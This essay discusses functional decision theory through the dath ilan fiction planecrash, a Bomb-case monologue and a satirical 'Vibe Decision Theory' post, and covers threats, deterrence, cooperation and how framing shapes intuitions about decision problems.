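Keltham is baffled that teachers in his new world punish their students. He argues that if someone threatens to break your arm unless you hand over your shoes, you should fight, even though a broken arm is worse than losing your shoes. This is good advice in dath ilan, his home world, where people expect one another to refuse and so have little reason to make threats. But someone in Cheliax may make the threat because most people there give in, without predicting what Keltham will do. FDT could then recommend handing over the shoes, just as it recommends paying a blackmailer who threatens everyone.

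Dath ilan is an easy place to follow FDT. According to L Rudolf L, the story strongly hints at its premise that the average person there resembles Yudkowsky. People who think alike, and know it, are in something close to the prisoner's dilemma with a twin. The story applies this idea to elections, where each voter belongs to a "decision-cohort" of people whose votes change along with theirs, so a single vote matters more than it seems to.

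But dath ilan's constitution does not depend on voters finding this argument satisfying. Its designers found that people felt powerless with only one vote among thousands, so each voter gives their vote to a Delegate they can talk to. A Delegate needs at least 50 votes, and gains less and less from each one beyond 200.

Dath ilan also doesn't rely on people to keep their agreements when no one is watching. In the thread *happy days increasing the universe-conquering capabilities of Lawful Evil*, Keltham and his class design a village from scratch. He first suggests that farmers who quarrel over a bargain can stop bargaining with each other. Tonia, a student, replies that this won't work once there are too many people to know everyone's reputation. So the class adds rules about who owns food and land, then contracts, then police to deal with thieves. A contract counts only if the police can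 observe whatever it depends on, which rules out paying people by how hard they worked.

Another student asks what happens if the police become corrupt. Keltham answers that the farmers can overpower them until the police get better weapons, and that dath ilan has no simple solution after that. Counting the annual rehearsals, dath ilan spends more on making sure its citizens could defeat a corrupt military than on the military itself. It also has an order of highly trained rationalists called Keepers, and another order that watches them. The authors thought that even ideal cooperators would need force to back up their cooperation.

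The students then ask how likely it is that dath ilan's government is secretly corrupt. Keltham, who once tried to check how much of the economy it could be hiding, guesses 2%. This sounds absurdly low to the students, who are deceiving him on their own government's behalf. Keltham understands the theory of cooperation far better than they do, but they know what he is like and he is wrong about them. In most decision problems, by contrast, the agent is told what the other side is like.

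### Deterrence without the mathematics

Dath ilan refuses to give in to threats, but it also deters people. Keltham says that if a tyranny somehow arose, everyone would wait for an obvious date, such as a solar eclipse, and rebel together. Someone who loses a shirt to a thief may spend more than the shirt is worth on catching him.

The story's way of distinguishing these resembles Yudkowsky's test for blackmail. An act is a threat if it makes sense only when the target gives in. Sending killers to live away from others protects people even if it deters nobody, so it is not a threat. Crucifying people who don't pay their taxes is a threat, because it achieves nothing unless it frightens others into paying. But hunting down the shirt thief also seems pointless unless it discourages theft, so the test would seem to count it as a threat too.

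L Rudolf L illustrates this difficulty with a real example. Eisenhower's government threatened massive nuclear retaliation if the Soviet Union took West Berlin. L Rudolf L asks how it could have proved to the Soviets that this was deterrence rather than a threat, if they had a strict rule of ignoring threats. L Rudolf L says that *planecrash* never gives the mathematics, and suspects that nobody has worked it out. The people of dath ilan can manage without a derivation because they mostly agree about what counts as a threat, whereas the Americans and the Soviets did not.

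The review also praises the characters' competence. They rarely act on impulse, they think hard about what everyone else will do, and the smarter side tends to win. That makes for satisfying fiction, but supporters of FDT have to show, among other things, that agents who reason this way really do better.

### Burning out of loyalty

Schmied's 2026 monologue for the agent in the Bomb case more directly tests whether a person could follow FDT. In this version, the safe box contains a glitter bomb, so taking it means hours of cleaning instead of paying $100. The agent sees the real bomb, panics, and wants to take the glitter. Then she remembers the great commitment and works out that it requires her to take the bomb. She curses the dead predictor, cries for twenty minutes and reaches for the safe box, but stops a few inches away because she would hate herself for betraying her past self. She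 paces for another hour, then takes the bomb.

Her behaviour is believable, but largely because Schmied gives her a motive that MacAskill's problem lacks. If she would rather burn than live with having betrayed herself, she should take the bomb even under CDT, much as the proud blackmail victim in *On Functional Decision Theory* should refuse. An agent who cares only about staying alive and avoiding housework would have to take the bomb without that motive, and a convincing speech for her would be harder to write.

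The monologue is also about the rare agent who finds a bomb, rather than the many with the same policy who find an empty box, so a reader who judges the policy by it sees all of the harm and almost none of the benefit. Yudkowsky's essay quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that films seldom show humankind suddenly going extinct, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. A story about an agent who finds an empty box would have the same problem.

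### A decision theory based on vibes

L Rudolf L's *VDT: a solution to decision theory*, published on 1 April 2025, satirizes judging decision theories by their verdicts. It argues that every existing theory gets at least one case wrong among Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion, the hitchhiker, the Bomb case and several others. It proposes "Vibe Decision Theory", which recommends whatever act the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet rates as having the best vibes. The chatbot pays the driver in the hitchhiker problem, cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and stays out of commitment races. After some adjustments to stop it from refusing or being silly, it gives "the reasonable answer" every time.

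L Rudolf L decides which answers the post treats as reasonable, and some readers disagreed. One said the post had shown FDT to be perfect, since they agreed with all of FDT's choices. Another would not cooperate unconditionally in the prisoner's dilemma, and thought people should probably design AIs to take the box with the bomb.

Some readers joked, but others discussed the parody seriously. One asked what use the formal theories are if a chatbot fits our intuitions better. Another replied that decision theory should also explain *why* one act is better than another, and that copying our verdicts only reinforces them. A third expected the method to fail on unfamiliar problems, because the chatbot had only learned to imitate human intuitions. The parody is a fair criticism of anyone who picks a theory by counting how many of its verdicts feel right. It has less force against Yudkowsky and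 Soares, who mostly argue from how much utility each theory's followers get.

### Whether the hitchhiker and the boxes differ only in the telling

Yudkowsky and Soares have their own reason to distrust verdicts about stories. They think the way the problems are told largely explains why many people would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem.

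One could reply that the hitchhiker's promise and her debt to her rescuer are real differences and ought to matter. L Rudolf L mentions that the story could show that pure selfishness is bad, and that most people aren't purely selfish anyway.

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the utilities already include everything the agent cares about. If she felt grateful, keeping the $1,000 would be worth less to her than it is in the problem. This is correct given how the problem is defined, but readers may be unable to ignore gratitude even though the stated utilities don't include it.

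Rewriting the stories would help separate the two explanations. In one version, a driverless car scans people stranded in the desert and picks up only those who would burn $1,000 on reaching the city. The passenger promises nothing and has nobody to thank, and burning the money benefits no one. Under FDT, she should burn it, for the same reason as before. If most people would now keep the money, the promise and the gratitude explain much of why they would pay in the original story.

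Conversely, we can add a promise to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is a poor man who put his life savings in box B because the agent promised to leave him the other $1,000. Someone who would take both boxes in the usual version might well keep her promise in this one. If adding or removing a promise always changes her verdict, she is responding to the ethics of promising, and her intuitions about the hitchhiker are not evidence for FDT.
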